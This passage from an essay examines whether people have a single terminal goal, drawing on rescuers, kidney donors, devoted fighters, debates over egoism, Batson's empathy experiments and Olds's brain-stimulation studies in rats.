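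Jason Leary, a police lieutenant in North Carolina, jumped into a flooded ravine to save a woman, but he could not find her and she drowned. The water swept him away too, and he grabbed at trees, signalled with his flashlight and held on to a rope that rescuers threw him. He evidently wanted to live as well as to save her. If saving her had been his only goal, he would have had no reason to hold on to the rope except to go back for her.

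Precautions during a rescue are weaker evidence. When Judd Bronson crawled across a frozen pond to reach a drowning woman, he put three large sticks under his body to spread his weight. He may have been thinking of his own safety, but he also couldn't have helped her if he had fallen through the ice.

### What certain death would reveal

A rescuer who is sure to die seems to show much more than one who takes a risk. The same calculation tells us how much more:

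| Rescuer's chance of surviving the jump | Child's chance without and with a rescue | The child's life must count for more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.7 | a third of the rescuer's |
| 0.4 | 0.1 and 0.7 | the rescuer's |
| 0 | 0.1 and 0.7 | 1.67 times the rescuer's |
| 0 | 0 and 1 | the rescuer's |

If a woman gives up her life to guarantee the survival of a child who would otherwise die, we learn only that she values the child's life more than her own. A parent might do this while wanting very much to live. To show that she values the child's life far more than her own, she would have to give up her life for a very small improvement in the child's chances. If she accepted certain death to raise the child's chance of survival by one in a thousand, she would have to value the child's life more than a thousand times as much as her own. Even then, she might place some value on her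 own life.

Someone who chooses certain death can also give up less than it appears. Suppose a grenade lands among four soldiers and gives each of them a 0.5 chance of dying. One soldier can throw himself on it, which is certain to kill him and save the others. He loses only his 0.5 chance of surviving, and each of his three friends gains 0.5. The act is worth it to him if he values each friend's life at more than a third of his own, because 1.5 times the value of a friend's life is then more than 0.5 times the value of his own. The same threshold applies to the woman who jumps into the river and will probably survive.

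These sums treat the rescuer's life as a single quantity, but it includes everything she would do with it. One of the men in Phraner's group, Anderson Chase Childers, was on a beach with his wife and three young children when he heard swimmers calling for help. He ran into the sea and drowned. His family must have been a large part of what he stood to lose. We can't conclude from his death that he didn't care about watching his children grow up.

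### Acting without weighing

If Rand and Epstein are right, few rescuers make this kind of calculation. The researchers suggest that people develop a habit of helping because, in daily life, it usually benefits them in the long run. In an emergency they follow the same habit, even though helping may kill them.

For someone who acts this way, the figure of one third may be misleading. If a woman jumps in after a drowning child out of habit, without considering the odds, we can't infer from her jump what odds she would accept after thinking about it. But her habit may still depend on the danger. She might run straight into a river but stop without thinking at the edge of a waterfall. In that case her behaviour involves a trade-off, even though she never consciously makes one. To find out, we would need to know what she would do at different odds, and nobody can run that experiment.

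A rescuer who decides quickly may be thinking only of the child, but research on goal shielding suggests that people can have goals they aren't thinking about, so a fast decision doesn't show that she has a single goal, even briefly. If she would stop running if the child scrambled out by himself, and turn round if she heard her own daughter fall in further upstream, she is still responding to other things she cares about, including her own safety. If nothing could have changed her course, the jump was more like pulling a hand off a hot stove, a reflex that tells us very little about what she wants for its own sake.

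Some quick decisions also depend on slower ones made years earlier. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* discusses the testimony of people who confronted a terrorist near London Bridge in 2019. One of them, Darryn Frost, said that while growing up in South Africa he had trained himself to override his fear when someone else was in need. Since he had to override his fear, he presumably still wanted to stay safe.

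By the duration test, a sudden rescue is at most a very short period in which one goal determines everything the rescuer does. Within minutes, Khan and Leary were trying to get themselves out of the water.

### Giving a kidney to a stranger

Donating a kidney to a stranger takes much longer. Doctors examine donors before the operation, and a donor can change her mind at any time, so a sudden impulse is not a plausible explanation.

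The danger is also much smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that the operation has a 1 in 3,000 chance of killing the donor and raises the recipient's chance of living another ten years by 0.3. If we ignore the pain and the time off work, donating is worthwhile if the donor values the stranger's life at least 1/900 as much as their own. Kidney donation is therefore a much better example of deliberate generosity than of self-sacrifice. It is interesting because hardly anyone does it, even though modest concern for strangers seems to be enough to justify it on these figures.

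Georgetown University's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* describes a 2014 study by Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at the university, and her colleagues. They scanned the brains of donors and 20 people who had never donated as the participants looked at frightened, angry and neutral faces. The donors' right amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, was larger on average and responded more strongly to the frightened faces. The donors were also relatively better at recognising fear. This suggests that they are more sensitive to other people's distress, but not that they lack any of the usual goals.

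A second study, by Kruti Vekaria, Marsh and colleagues, measured *social discounting*, which is the tendency to give up less for people who are less close to us. Georgetown University (2017) describes how 21 donors and 39 other people chose whether to keep money or share it with each of seven people. The closest was at social distance 1 and the most distant, practically a stranger, at 100. Most people's choices roughly follow this formula:

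*v* = *V*₀ / (1 + *kN*)

Here *v* is the amount someone would give up for a person at distance *N*, *V*₀ is the amount before any discounting, and *k* is how quickly that amount falls with distance. Suppose *V*₀ is $80. With a *k* of 0.05, someone would give up about $76 for the person closest to them but only about $13 for a near-stranger. If *k* were a quarter as large, they would give up about $36 for the near-stranger.

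In Vekaria's study, the donors' generosity fell much less with social distance than other people's did. Kalenscher (2017), in a commentary on the study, says that the donors valued a complete stranger's welfare about as much as other people valued that of a good acquaintance. The donors did not feel any closer to strangers than the others did. But he points out that the money was imaginary, and that the donors probably knew the researchers were studying them because of their altruism. They may have given the answers they thought people expected.

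Later research has dealt with the first problem. In *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, Amormino, Kagel and colleagues tested 59 donors and 71 other people, and told them that one randomly picked choice would lead to a real payment of a tenth of the amount. The donors were again more generous to distant people. In *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023) found the same in a larger group. Their estimate implies that *k* is about a quarter as large for donors as for other people, with a wide margin of error.

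Rhoads and colleagues also studied 27 Carnegie medallists. Like most of the other altruists, the medallists scored higher than ordinary people on honesty and humility, a trait that includes being unwilling to exploit others. They were also less prone to being overwhelmed by their own distress in emergencies. But their social discounting did not differ significantly from that of ordinary people. The sample was too small to be sure, and the results are compatible with a *k* anywhere from about a ninth of the usual figure to twice it. Still, someone may risk death for a stranger without being unusually willing to give strangers money.

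Monism predicts something much more extreme than reduced discounting. A donor who cared only about the other person's welfare would share the money every time, however much she could have kept. The donors' generosity does have limits, so by the trade-off test they want other things too. (A donor could in principle keep the larger sum in order to give it to charity, but that wouldn't explain why she gave up more for her friends than for strangers.)

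Amormino and colleagues also tested whether donors would give up other people's money. In one choice, participants could give $145 to the person closest to them, or split $150 equally between that person and someone more distant. Donors were more likely than other participants to split the money. The researchers also asked the person closest to each participant about their relationship, and found no significant difference in its quality. This suggests that helping strangers hadn't crowded out everything else in the donors' lives, since their families and friends would probably have noticed. The evidence is only moderately strong, because people on bad terms with a donor were unlikely to take part. The donors' friends and relatives were also more generous than most people, which may be why they didn't mind the donors helping strangers.

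In *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022) compared 61 donors with 58 similar people. They had predicted that the two groups would differ in their basic values, but found no difference. Preventing harm was the only moral concern in the study that the donors cared about more. Samples of this size could miss small differences, but the donors seem to have much the same goals as everyone else, with more weight on preventing harm.

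In *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others*, Rhoads et al. consider whether donors are so generous because they make an effort to overcome their selfishness or because they value strangers more than most people do. Neither explanation supports the view that people have a single terminal goal, because a donor who has to overcome selfishness still has selfish goals, and one who values strangers more can also value other things.

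### Dying for a group or a cause

Some people are willing to die for a group or an idea, and may stay willing for years. This makes them better candidates for having a single terminal goal than rescuers or donors.

The psychologist William Swann and his colleagues attribute people's willingness to risk their lives for others to *identity fusion*, a feeling of being one with a group, a person or a value. Researchers measure it by asking how strongly people agree with statements such as "I am one with my country". In Swann's original study, 41% of people counted as fused with their group. The figure was over 70% among the campaigners in *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists*. The fused campaigners were more likely than the others to say they would fight for their group or die to save another member.

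One source of fusion seems to be going through something terrible together. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* tested this in groups including military veterans, football fans and martial artists. It found that shared pain produces fusion, which can make people willing to fight and die for the group.

The anthropologist Scott Atran adds the idea of a *sacred value*, which a person refuses to exchange for money or comfort. In *What Sustains Wars* (2025), he calls people who combine sacred values with fusion "devoted actors". His first example is Leonidas, king of Sparta. According to Plutarch, the Persian king Xerxes offered to make Leonidas sole ruler of Greece if he changed sides, and Leonidas replied that he would rather die for Greece.

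Leonidas's refusal resembles what we would expect from someone with a single goal, but the offer was a poor test. Accepting it would have meant betraying Greece, so he couldn't have had the throne without giving up his cause. His refusal would also fit lexical priority, with Greece ranked above his other goals. (Plutarch was also writing almost six centuries later.)

In 2017 Ángel Gómez, Atran and their colleagues reported on interviews with fighters at the front line against Islamic State in Iraq, along with a series of online studies. They linked willingness to fight and die to three things: commitment to sacred values and to a group with which the fighter's identity was fused, readiness to abandon family for those values, and a belief that spiritual strength matters more than weapons. Readiness to abandon family is the most relevant to monism, because it suggests that the cause can outweigh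 even the strongest attachments. But leaving would hardly be a sacrifice for a fighter who had stopped caring about his family, so the finding is better evidence of how fighters rank their goals than of how many they have.

Research on other fighters supports this. *Identity fusion can foster intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate* mentions a study of the 2011 Libyan revolution in which almost half of the front-line fighters felt more fused with their battalion than with their families. The researchers asked which bond was stronger, so a fighter who chose his battalion might still have had a very strong bond with his family. More than half of the fighters did not choose their battalion.

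A monist could argue that fusion turns several goals into one. *Shared Negative Experiences Lead to Identity Fusion via Personal Reflection* says that fusion blurs the distinction between helping the group and helping oneself. Perhaps a fused soldier has one goal, the good of "us", which includes his own. By the content test, this works only if the good of "us" is one kind of thing. For a soldier it might include his friends' lives, his country's independence and his regiment's honour, and he may have to choose between them, for example when his commander tells him to leave a wounded friend behind. (Whether a person who feels this way is really acting selfishly is a separate question.)

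Fusion can also fade. Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues (2025), in *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, surveyed almost 23,000 people in Spain over six years. On a scale from 0 to 6, average fusion with the country rose from 2.31 in 2019 to 2.72 in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and fell to 2.21 by 2022. In Ukraine, fusion with the country and with democracy rose just after the war began and had fallen eight months later, although the war was still going on.

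Each survey questioned different people, so the results show changes in the average but not whether the most devoted people changed. Probably few of the Spanish participants were ready to die for Spain anyway. But Swann and his colleagues, who originally thought that fusion was irrevocable, now describe it as resilient. Someone who is ready to die for a cause this year may not feel the same way for the rest of his life.

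### Saying and doing

Most research on dying for a cause measures what people say they would do. In 2014, Jocelyn Bélanger and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures a person's readiness to suffer and die for a cause, whatever the cause. They tested it in eight studies with more than 2,900 people, including a group of terrorists, and found the scores were stable over time and related to some costly behaviour. But agreeing that a cause is worth dying for is very different from dying for it, and most people who agree will never have to decide whether to do it.

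*Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* has the same limitation. In six online surveys, it compared fusion, sacred values and moral convictions as predictors of whether people endorse fighting and dying for a cause. All three were related to endorsement, and fusion was the strongest predictor. This may only mean that the questions measured fusion better than they measured the other two.

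Bautista and colleagues mention some evidence about behaviour, from studies in which fused people gave more of their own money to a group member in need, or wrote letters of support after the Boston Marathon bombing. These people did act, but they gave up far less than their lives. The fighters in Iraq had at least gone to the front, although most of them had not yet made the sacrifices they described.

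Stated values can be a poor guide to behaviour even among people who have proved their generosity. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* studied organ donors and effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In both groups, people who believed more strongly in helping everyone impartially did not donate more effectively in the study's donation task. We know what the Carnegie medallists did, but much less about what they were prepared to do. The reverse is true of people who fill in questionnaires about martyrdom.

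Suicide bombers stay committed for a long time and face certain death, so they are probably the most serious candidates for having a single terminal goal. Atran says that they don't respond to ordinary calculations of gains and losses, and will sacrifice even their families. That would fit an extreme motivational imbalance, but they might still want other things.

If a suicide bomber could destroy the same target by remote control, his cause would gain just as much, and whether he lived or died would make no further difference to it. If he would rather live, he wants something besides the success of his cause. The same is true if he would rather die, perhaps because he expects to reach paradise. Only a man with no preference would fit the monist's description. Some recruiters promise bombers paradise or support for their families, which suggests that they don't expect to find many such men.

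## Whether self-sacrifice shows that people want more than their own good

Philosophers have mostly used self-sacrifice to argue against egoism, the theory that people ultimately want only their own good. In 1751 Hume described a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child, then dies of grief when the child's death frees her from the work. He asked what she could hope to gain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought such cases put the burden of proof on egoists, who had not yet shown that self-interest could explain them.

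Egoists can answer that people are often wrong about their own motives, so the mother's belief that she acts for her child doesn't prove that she does. They must then explain what she, or anyone who dies for someone else, could gain by it.

### The soldier and the grenade

The usual modern example is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect the people around him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if we could ask him why, he would say he wanted to save the others or that it was his duty, and would find it ridiculous to call the act self-interested. Egoists have several arguments that the act was self-interested.

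A soldier who dies to save his friends may expect a reward in heaven. If he is certain of it, he gives up little by dying, and we learn little about how much he cares for his friends. But this can't explain soldiers who expect no afterlife, and even a believer may not be acting for the reward. He expects both to reach heaven and to save his friends, and either could be his reason. To separate the two, we would need to know whether he would still do it if he thought he would get the same reward for taking cover.

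He may have wanted to escape guilt, believing that death would be better for him than living with having let the others die. The Encyclopedia accepts that this could be true of some soldiers but sees no reason to think it is true of them all. It also points out that guilt may depend on already wanting to do the right thing. A man who didn't care whether his friends lived, or whether he had done his duty, would have little to feel guilty about.

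He may have enjoyed a last moment of satisfaction. But if he had two seconds to feel proud and would otherwise have lived another forty years, those two seconds would have to be about 600 million times as pleasant as the average second he gave up to make up for the loss. An egoist could say that he was too panicked to think beyond the next few seconds. But he also felt terror and perhaps pain in those seconds, and diving behind a wall would have brought immediate relief.

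Finally, the soldier may have learned to help because people rewarded him for it, first as a child and then in the army. As with Slote's theory, this would support egoism only if such desires soon faded once the rewards stopped, and the Encyclopedia says nobody has produced evidence that they do. His death isn't evidence either way, because although no reward could follow it, his desire to help had no time to fade.

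A cleaner test of whether the soldier wants only to avoid guilt would be to offer him a safe place to hide and a pill that would make him forget the grenade. If he does, he should take the pill and hide.

Egoists who have exhausted these replies sometimes return to the argument that Butler answered, that the soldier was pursuing his own interests because he did what he most wanted. The Encyclopedia compares him with a second soldier, who pushes someone else onto the grenade to save himself. By the egoists' argument, the two men are equally selfish.

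### The mother who dies for her son

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky explains the mistake in this last reply more precisely. He imagines a philosopher who says a mother helps her son only because believing he is well makes her happy. Someone objects that she might die pushing him out of the way of a truck, which would not make her happy. The philosopher replies that she still valued that choice above the others because of the importance she felt it had.

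Yudkowsky calls this a type error, a programmer's term for using one kind of data where a program needs another. In the decision system he used for the sister and the penicillin, outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility. Both are numbers, but they measure different things, as wind speed and temperature do. The philosopher claimed that the only outcomes the mother values are her own states of mind. He then defended this claim about outcomes with a fact about actions, that she preferred pushing her son out of the way to everything else she could do.

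Suppose two mothers face the truck, each certain of what will happen. One cares only that her son lives, and the other cares only about her own happiness.

| What happens | Utility if she wants her son to live | Utility if she wants only her own happiness |
|---|---|---|
| She pushes him clear and dies | 10 | 0 |
| She stays back and he dies | 0 | 3 |

The first mother pushes her son clear and the second stays back. Each ranks her own choice highest, as any agent of this kind would, whatever it wanted. So we can't tell which of the two a mother is from how much importance she attaches to her choice.

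The philosopher might also argue that the mother can act only on what is in her mind, and so must be aiming at something in her mind. Yudkowsky accepts that she has to imagine her son alive before she can choose to save him. But she is trying to keep him alive, not just to imagine him alive. If she wanted only to believe that he was alive, she wouldn't care whether the belief was true.

To test this, suppose the mother could choose in advance between two futures in which the truck hits her and she lives for another hour. In the first, her son is safe but the doctors wrongly tell her that he died. In the second, he is dead but they tell her that he is safe. If she would choose the first, she wants something other than her own peace of mind.

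Yudkowsky's argument refutes a bad defence of egoism, but it does not show what real mothers want. An egoist can still explain the sacrifice by outcomes alone. If the second mother expects grief so terrible that living with it has a utility of −5, she will also push her son clear, since death is worth 0 to her. An egoist can also treat the feeling of importance as a real pleasure that the mother has before she dies. This avoids the type error but faces the same difficulty as the soldier's last moment of satisfaction.

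### Whether self-sacrifice is possible at all

Some philosophers think that what is good for a person is getting what they want. In 1980 Mark Overvold pointed out that a simple version of this view makes self-sacrifice impossible. Suppose the best thing for a person is whatever they most want, all things considered. The soldier chose freely and knew what would happen, so dying for his friends was what he most wanted. Dying was therefore the best thing for him, so he sacrificed nothing.

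Overvold thought it obvious that people can sacrifice their own good, so he rejected the simple version. He proposed that only some desires count towards a person's good, roughly those for things that involve the person and so require them to exist. The soldier's friends can go on living without him, so his desire that they live would not count. Many philosophers who connect a person's good with their desires restrict those desires in a similar way, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they disagree about which desires are about oneself.

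In 2011 Chris Heathwood replied that the restriction is unnecessary. A theory can count every desire and still allow self-sacrifice, as long as it adds up how well a person's desires are satisfied over their whole life, instead of asking only what they want most when they choose. Suppose the soldier's wish to save his friends has a strength of 100, and his wish to survive is weaker, so he lies down on the grenade. For simplicity, we can compare just two parts of his life:

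| | He dies | He takes cover |
|---|---|---|
| His wish that his friends live | +100 | −100 |
| Desires he satisfies over the next forty years | 0 | +1,000 |
| Total | +100 | +900 |

He acts on his strongest desire, but he still makes a real sacrifice, because his life as a whole contains much less satisfaction than it would have if he had taken cover. However, the theory also implies that if his wish to save his friends had a strength of 1,000, he would be better off dead, since dying would give him a total of 1,000 and taking cover a total of 0. Some people will find this hard to accept.

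Heathwood's reply also matters for egoism. If a person's good is whatever they most want at the time, egoism is true of everyone by definition. If it is the satisfaction of their desires over a lifetime, egoism is the claim that people always try to get as much of that satisfaction as they can, which could be false. A soldier who knows how much he is giving up seems to be a counterexample.

### Letting people walk away

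Batson and his colleagues used experiments with electric shocks to study why people who feel empathy for someone are more likely to help. Batson uses "empathy" to mean feelings such as compassion and tenderness towards a person in need. According to the *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, described in *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991), these feelings produce a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the other person. The main alternative was that people help to relieve their own distress at watching someone suffer.

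The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes a 1981 experiment in which students watched what they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks as she worked on a task. (She was acting, and the broadcast was a recording.) Elaine showed obvious discomfort and said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether they would take her place.

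The researchers tried to increase some students' empathy by having them read a questionnaire suggesting that Elaine's interests and values were very similar to their own. Other students read one suggesting that hers were very different. The researchers also varied whether students who refused to take her place could leave at once or would have to watch her go through eight more trials. Leaving would relieve the students' own distress but not Elaine's.

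| | Free to leave | Must keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Little empathy, on either theory | Few help | Many help |
| Strong empathy, if students want only relief | Few help | Many help |
| Strong empathy, if students want Elaine's suffering to stop | Many help | Many help |

The results matched the last row. Students who felt strong empathy were willing to take Elaine's place even when they could easily leave. Several later experiments found the same pattern with a different person in need and other ways of making it easy to leave.

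An egoist can object that leaving the room doesn't stop people from thinking about what they saw. Someone who walked away from their own mother in distress would expect to keep worrying about her. Students who felt close to Elaine may have helped because they expected her to stay on their minds. In 2009 Eric Stocks and his colleagues tested this by varying how easily people expected to forget the person in need. Empathy still went with more helping when people expected to forget fairly easily, which is close to the result we would want from the soldier's pill.

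Batson's group tested other selfish motives in much the same way. If people help to avoid guilt, they should help less when they have a good excuse. But people who felt strong empathy helped just as much when the researchers gave them an excuse by letting them believe that few others had volunteered. If people help to feel proud, they should be less pleased when someone else solves the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the mood of people who felt strong empathy depended on whether the other person still needed help, not on whether they themselves had helped.

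People might also help others because they fear disapproval. In a 1986 experiment by Jim Fultz, Batson and others, students read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student who wanted a friend. The researchers told some to imagine how she felt and others to read objectively, then gave them all a chance to spend time with her. Some believed that both Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused, while others replied in sealed envelopes and believed that nobody would know. Students who had imagined how Janet felt offered more time in both cases.

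*Empirical Approaches to Altruism* points out, however, that some students may have believed God would know if they refused, despite the sealed envelopes, and would punish them for it, especially when they felt sorry for the person. This is the afterlife reply again, and Batson's experiments did not rule it out. It should be testable, because if it is right, atheists who feel empathy should help less when nobody is watching.

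### When another person feels like part of oneself

A different objection is that people who feel strong empathy no longer fully separate themselves from the person they are helping. In the experiment with Elaine, the researchers produced empathy by making her seem similar to the student, which might also have made the student identify with her. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues argue in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* that this feeling of "oneness" explains the helping.

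In the first of their three studies, 90 students each imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a family member had just been evicted. They chose how much help they would give, from nothing or an apartment guide up to a place to stay, and rated their distress, sadness and empathy. To measure oneness, the researchers asked them which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best represented the relationship, and how much they would use the word "we" to describe it.

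In all three studies, students who felt more empathy were willing to help more, even after the researchers accounted for distress and sadness. Once they also accounted for oneness, empathy no longer predicted helping, but oneness still did. Cialdini and his colleagues concluded that empathy matters mainly as a sign of oneness. Batson and others found problems with the studies' methods, and reported that empathy did affect helping in two experiments that avoided these problems.

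Even if Cialdini is right about what predicts helping, it is not clear that this supports egoism. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is acting for herself, because she will be the same person at 70. But someone who sees a friend as very like herself, or calls the two of them "we", does not usually believe that they are one person. The philosopher Joshua May remarks that anyone who really believed that they existed in two bodies would be delusional.

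Cialdini and colleagues say that the merging of self and other is conceptual, so nobody expects to feel the pain when a friend stubs a toe. They call this oneness "nonaltruistic" rather than egoistic because they think the distinction between selfish and selfless loses its meaning when people feel it.

The same applies to a soldier who feels fused with his unit. He may think of its survival as his own, but to protect his friends from a grenade, he has to cover it with his own body. He knows which body is his, and that he will not be alive to enjoy the unit's survival. Calling the unit's good "his own good" because he identifies with it changes the meaning of the phrase, and his goal still includes the lives of people who will outlive him.

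Cialdini's group also criticised Batson for ruling out selfish motives one at a time. The students who could walk away from Elaine might have helped because they wanted to avoid guilt, while those who had an excuse not to feel guilty might have helped because they wanted to stop feeling upset. This is a fair criticism of any single experiment. To refute egoism conclusively, researchers would need to rule out every plausible selfish motive at once in a single case of helping.

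### What the experiments have settled

The experiments from the 1980s were small, and recent attempts to repeat them have had mixed results. William McAuliffe and his colleagues found clear support for the link between empathy and helping in a 2018 online study of 680 people. But when McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough repeated the Janet Arnold experiment with many more people in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation* (2024), they did not get the original result. Participants who had imagined how she felt were not significantly more likely to volunteer than those who had read objectively.

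This failure weakens the evidence for Batson's theory, but it doesn't support the rival theory that people help because they fear disapproval. Participants were no more likely to volunteer when others would know their decision than when it was secret. Those who reported more concern for the person in need helped more, but we can't tell from this correlation whether the concern caused the helping.

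*Empathy and Prosocial Learning* describes a similar problem in three experiments with 1,188 people, who learned on behalf of real people in need. Trying to increase participants' empathy had no effect on how well they learned, although those who felt more concern did slightly better. In *Empathic Concern and Altruistic Allocation Under Loss Framing*, Yamamoto and Hashimoto also doubt that earlier studies separated concern for others from concern for reputation.

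The Stanford Encyclopedia's two articles on the subject give different verdicts on Batson's experiments. Its article on egoism calls the results very bad news for the theory. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, which is about the experiments themselves, says that Batson made a strong case against many egoistic explanations but did not prove that people are altruistic. Part of the difference is that the second article sets a higher standard. Proving altruism requires ruling out selfish motives and also ultimate desires to be fair, obey God or follow the customs of one's group. Any of these other desires would be enough to refute egoism, because none is a desire for one's own good.

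People may also help others from habit or instinct, without any ultimate desire behind the act. The Encyclopedia counts this against egoism, which it treats here as a theory of all behaviour. Such help is less of a problem for the claim that people have only one terminal goal, since a reflex can be helpful without serving any goal.

Egoism looks unlikely but not conclusively refuted. Its defenders have to propose a different hidden motive each time researchers rule out the last one. But the main experiments against it are less secure than they seemed when Batson published them, and none of them tested a sacrifice like falling on a grenade to save others.

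### How people could come to want another person's good

Natural selection tends to eliminate organisms that sacrifice themselves, but this does not show that people are egoists, because an act can have an altruistic motive without being a biological sacrifice. Biologists call an act altruistic if it reduces the organism's own chances of leaving descendants and increases another's, whatever the motive. A mother who wants her child to thrive for the child's own sake has an altruistic motive, but feeding the child is not altruistic in the biologist's sense, because it helps her to leave descendants.

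Sober and Wilson argue that a direct wish for a child's good would produce parental care more reliably than a purely hedonistic motive. A parent who wants only pleasure will help her distressed child only if she feels bad enough about the distress to act and believes that helping is the best way to feel better. Sober and Wilson also see no reason to think that the direct wish was less available to natural selection or used more energy.

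If each of these three steps works nine times out of ten, all three will work together only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A direct wish for the child's good that works nine times out of ten would be more reliable. A parent with both motives would fail to help less than 3% of the time, if the motives fail independently.

Sober and Wilson's argument depends on its figures, which is one reason critics such as Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder are not persuaded. If each of the three steps in the hedonistic route worked 99 times out of 100, the parent would help 97% of the time without any other motive. The argument also doesn't directly explain why a soldier would die for men who are not related to him.

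Learning could explain that, if his friends' company and approval had rewarded him for caring about them. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz's (2019) theory of whether a desire acquired this way is still altruistic. They classify desires by the process that produced them as well as by their goals. Learning from reward is a very old process, found even in sea slugs, and Piccinini and Schulz think it evolved because it benefits the animal that learns. They call a desire for another person's good "classical" altruism if it comes from a process that evolved to benefit others, or appears by accident, and "non-classical" altruism if it comes from a selfish process such as learning from reward.

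On this view, a soldier who learned to care about his friends because it felt good is still altruistic, despite the selfish origin. But Piccinini and Schulz also count it as non-classical altruism when someone still wants another person's good only as a means to their own. That groups together people with different terminal goals. If a salesman learned to be kind to customers for the commission and is still kind to them after he retires, he wants their good for its own sake, unlike a salesman who is kind only for the commission.

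Learning from reward may not be the whole explanation, since very young children also help spontaneously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello in which toddlers crossed a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult had dropped, even if they had to stop playing with a new toy. The toddlers helped without being rewarded and without a parent watching. There is also some evidence that rewarding children for helping makes them less inclined to help later, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they helped only for rewards. The toddlers may still have wanted approval, or have learned to help from earlier rewards, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from experiments designed to rule out selfish motives.

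### From refuting egoism to pluralism

A single soldier who died purely for his friends' sake would refute egoism, because egoism is a claim about everyone. But he would not show that most people have several terminal goals. He might care only about his friends, and have eaten, slept and stayed alive until then only so that he could protect them. Another man who dives for cover might care only about himself, and a third might want only to do his duty. Each would have exactly one terminal goal, so monism could be true even if egoism were false.

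To establish pluralism, we need evidence that the same person wants both someone else's good and something that doesn't serve it. One of Batson's experiments from 1983 comes close to providing it. The researchers told participants that if they took the other person's place, they would receive the strongest of four levels of shock, "clearly painful but not harmful". This time, even people who reported considerable empathy tended to leave if they could.

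The simplest explanation is that people wanted both to spare the other person and to stay comfortable, and put their own comfort first when helping became too painful. An egoist might think their true motive was comfort alone, but it is then hard to explain why people in the earlier experiments accepted milder shocks when they were free to go. Nor could they have wanted only to spare the other person, since the stronger shocks should not then have put them off. Different people took part in each experiment, so this is evidence about people in general and not proof that any one of them would have changed their mind. A researcher could get closer to proof by offering the same person several levels of shock and finding the point at which they stop volunteering.

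## Animals offered brain stimulation or drugs

In the 1950s the psychologist James Olds put electrodes in rats' brains and let them press a lever for three short bursts of current. To get three more, a rat had to cross a metal grid to a second lever, and Olds increased the shocks from the grid until the rat stopped crossing. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that well-fed rats put up with far more pain for stimulation than rats that had gone a day without food did for a meal.

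The rats wanted the brain stimulation very much, but they would only accept so much pain for it, so it wasn't the only thing that mattered to them. Some rats did starve themselves, but only when the electrode was in certain places and they had to choose between stimulation and food. The popular version of these experiments, in which a rat presses a lever until it dies, leaves out these conditions.

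### How much the rats pressed

*James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) describes how Olds and Peter Milner discovered by accident that a rat would seek out brain stimulation. They meant to stimulate the midbrain, but Olds was new to the surgery and the electrode ended up too far forward. He switched on the current whenever the rat was in a particular corner of a table top, and the rat kept going back there. When he chose a different spot, the rat went there instead. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate themselves.

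When the lever did nothing, a rat pressed it about 25 times by accident in the first hour and no more than about five times an hour after that. Rats with an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger, thirst and body temperature, often pressed 5,000 times an hour. Olds recorded up to 7,000 presses an hour at a site in the midbrain. Each press gave at most half a second of current.

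Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook caption, mentions rats that pressed for 24 hours without rest. In Olds's 48-hour record of one rat, it pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain seemed to be satisfied much sooner. One of them pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for one hour or all 24.

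In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) let a rat press a lever for brain stimulation at any time for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 840,000 in total, and showed no sign of stopping when they ended the experiment. A rat can't live for 20 days without water, so this one must have left the lever to drink. A rat that pressed 5,000 times an hour without eating, drinking or sleeping would need a week to reach 840,000 presses.

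### The rats that starved

The best-known evidence that rats starve themselves for brain stimulation comes from a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy. Their rats could get food for only one hour a day. When the researchers offered stimulation during the same hour, six of the 14 rats spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved. The other eight kept their weight. Whether a rat starved depended on where its electrode was.

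The choice was unusually harsh because a rat that spent the hour on stimulation couldn't eat for the next 23 hours. Rats that can feed for only a short time each day may also starve if they have unlimited access to a running wheel, but people don't conclude from this that running is all they want.

In the same year, Spies gave hungry rats a series of choices between food and stimulation. Seven rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus chose stimulation about 16 times in 19 and food the rest of the time, though some of the food choices may have been mistakes. Eight rats with electrodes elsewhere had switched to food by the time they had gone 48 hours without it.

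Spies suggested that the current had short-circuited the brain's hunger system, so the starving rats no longer felt they needed food. Routtenberg thought the current might have reduced their appetite by changing their temperature, blood sugar and activity. If either was right, the rats weren't giving up something they wanted, and we could learn little from their behaviour about how they ranked food and stimulation.

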